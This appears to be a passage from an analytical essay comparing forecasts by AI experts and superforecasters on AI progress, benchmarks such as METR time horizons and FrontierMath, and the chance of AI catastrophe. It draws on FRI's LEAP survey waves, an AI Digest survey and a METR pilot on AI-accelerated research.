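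The postmortem survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, which is closer to the 2026 definition. In that survey, the median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13% among superforecasters and 20% among AI experts. The 2026 medians imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2047 for superforecasters (0.8 × 50%) and about 60% by 2065 for experts (0.8 × 75%). These figures multiply the median chance that AGI arrives this century by the chance that it arrives by the given year if it does. Multiplying medians is crude, and the earlier definition may have been stricter because it did not exclude physical work. Even so, the rise is so large that both groups have probably raised their forecasts of AGI since 2022.

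Only one comparison follows the same people over time. In the first and eighth waves, FRI asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17.

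Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level. The superforecasters' shift is clearer in the level each person thought most likely, which was most often a technology of the decade in 2025 and a technology of the century in 2026.

### How forecasts made after 2022 have fared

The superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts on METR's time-horizon benchmark. The benchmark measures the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. The median superforecaster expected an AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

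The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 already look too low. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for December were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Within three weeks, the best horizon had grown by nearly as much as the median panellist expected over eight months.

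The experts' two answers also imply a sharp slowdown. They have the length rising from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December 2026, a doubling every seven months, and then reaching eight hours in 2030, a doubling only every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, with a doubling every 10 to 20 months over the second period.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on the panel's fourth wave, had already concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In 2025, for example, the median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath's three easier tiers to reach 75% by 2030. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its GPT-6 Astra model had scored 98% on the fourth and hardest tier. If the model also does well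 on the easier tiers, the forecast was beaten about four years early.

Experts who joined a panel after ChatGPT's release therefore made the same kind of error as the tournament's participants. But the 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, made mostly accurate benchmark forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI found that their uncertainty was about right too. Respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and about 81% of the ranges across the five benchmarks did, although a later correction to one result may change this slightly.

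These respondents were far from a representative sample of experts. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. They did not consistently overestimate progress, as people with such views might be expected to do.

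Their forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained it. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

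Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The weapons forecast was the furthest off. Many respondents focused on whether a model could invent a new threat and overlooked how much it might help people with only basic training.

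The survey also provides a small test of whether beliefs about AI's long-run pace affect short-run forecasting accuracy. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher forecasts on benchmarks such as FrontierMath than people who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, with the later group slightly ahead by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). McCluskey's point about the tournament, that people disagree over how far benchmarks measure general ability, applies here too. Epoch AI sees this disagreement as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

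In its fifth wave, LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that FRI's short summary made the superforecasters' answers look more bullish than the full report did. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* separately concludes that several AI systems have probably matched superforecasters.

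### Estimates of catastrophe since 2025

LEAP has come closest to repeating a tournament question about AI risk in its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists gave the chance of an AI catastrophe at the tournament's threshold, the death of 10% of humanity (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). But they answered twice, once assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's summary gives medians only for the experts.

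| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 2% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters' 2022 estimates are close to what the LEAP experts expect in a slow world, and the AI experts' 2022 estimates are close to what the LEAP experts expect in a rapid one. This would follow from the capability-belief hypothesis if the superforecasters had been picturing the slow world and the AI experts the rapid one.

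The two groups would have needed extremely different beliefs about AI progress for those beliefs to explain their disagreement about catastrophe. The LEAP medians for 2100 differ by eight percentage points between the slow and rapid scenarios, so moving ten points of probability from slow to rapid adds only about 0.8 points to the risk. Even going from certainty about the slow scenario to certainty about the rapid one would add less than the tournament's 9.9-point gap on catastrophe, and the groups' benchmark forecasts were much closer together than those two positions. The ratios are more similar, at fivefold between the scenarios and 5.6-fold between the tournament groups, but the fivefold difference also applies only to people who are certain of opposite scenarios.

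These figures show no sign that experts have become more worried as AI has improved. Treating the first wave's scenario shares, 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, as probabilities gives a rough overall estimate for the LEAP experts, despite the problem described above. The remaining 49% belongs to a moderate scenario, whose risk presumably lies between 2% and 10%. The overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 is then between 3.8% and 7.8%, below the tournament AI experts' 12%. The panels differ too much for this to show that experts' estimates have fallen, and it is at most a reason to doubt that a typical expert's estimate has risen a lot.

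The superforecasters are now more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. Their median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters and experts both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A forecaster can expect a smaller disaster and still doubt that AI will kill 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Some panellists argued in their written answers that a smaller disaster would prompt safeguards that prevent the larger one.

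The published results of these waves include no forecast of AI extinction, so they provide no later figure to compare with the tournament's 0.38% and 3%.

### The pilot on faster AI research

One could test the capability-belief hypothesis directly by asking both groups to assume the same burst of progress and comparing their estimates of what follows. METR (2025) tried this with FRI in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI that automates AI research would triple the pace of progress.

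The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation developers use with improvements in their methods. A model trained with twice the computation, using methods that need half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, or a millionfold in total, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that in two years.

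| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 8% | 20% | 2.5 |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | 18% | 20.5% | 1.1 |
| Each of four extreme events | under 0.5% | over 18% | over 36 |

As the second row shows, about 86% of the disagreement over acceleration, measured in orders of magnitude, would disappear if AI systems outdid human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Nearly all of the movement would come from the superforecasters. Both groups thought they would learn little from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, whose machine learning tasks take only about a day, since many of them already expected such scores by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters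 would remain much more doubtful.

The four extreme events included world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap between the groups on any of these outcomes. METR describes the increases only in words. Both groups' estimates rose significantly and by similar factors, so the superforecasters' estimates stayed small. If the factor were two, for example, an expert's estimate would rise from 18% to 36% and a superforecaster's from 0.5% to 1%, so the expert's would still be 36 times as high.

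The first and last rows also limit how much beliefs about acceleration could explain. The experts thought a threefold acceleration 2.5 times as likely, and the extreme events more than 36 times as likely. Even if every extreme event required a threefold acceleration, the disagreement about acceleration would account for at most 26% of the gap over extreme events, measured on a log scale. The true share is probably smaller, because some of the events could happen without any acceleration.

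The written answers suggest where the rest of the disagreement came from. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing physical and technical barriers and human intervention. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how capable the accelerated AI would be, which the question did not specify.

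The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and METR says their answers differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The experts all had some experience forecasting AI trends, but only one had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that they do not represent AI experts in general. Still, the pattern matches the postmortem survey, in which a sixfold gap in extinction estimates remained when respondents assumed AGI.

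Forecasters have agreed on risk more easily when they had a measured result to discuss. Active Site, a research group, ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps novices do laboratory molecular biology. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked superforecasters and experts to predict the outcome and estimate the risk from biological weapons. FRI's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their risk estimates converged into a notably narrower range after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. By contrast, FRI reported that neither camp in the 2023 debate project moved much after weeks of argument. The biology forecasters saw the results and the forecasts together, so seeing other people's numbers may have narrowed the range as much as the trial did. They were also estimating a danger with a known mechanism,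 one step of which an experiment could test.
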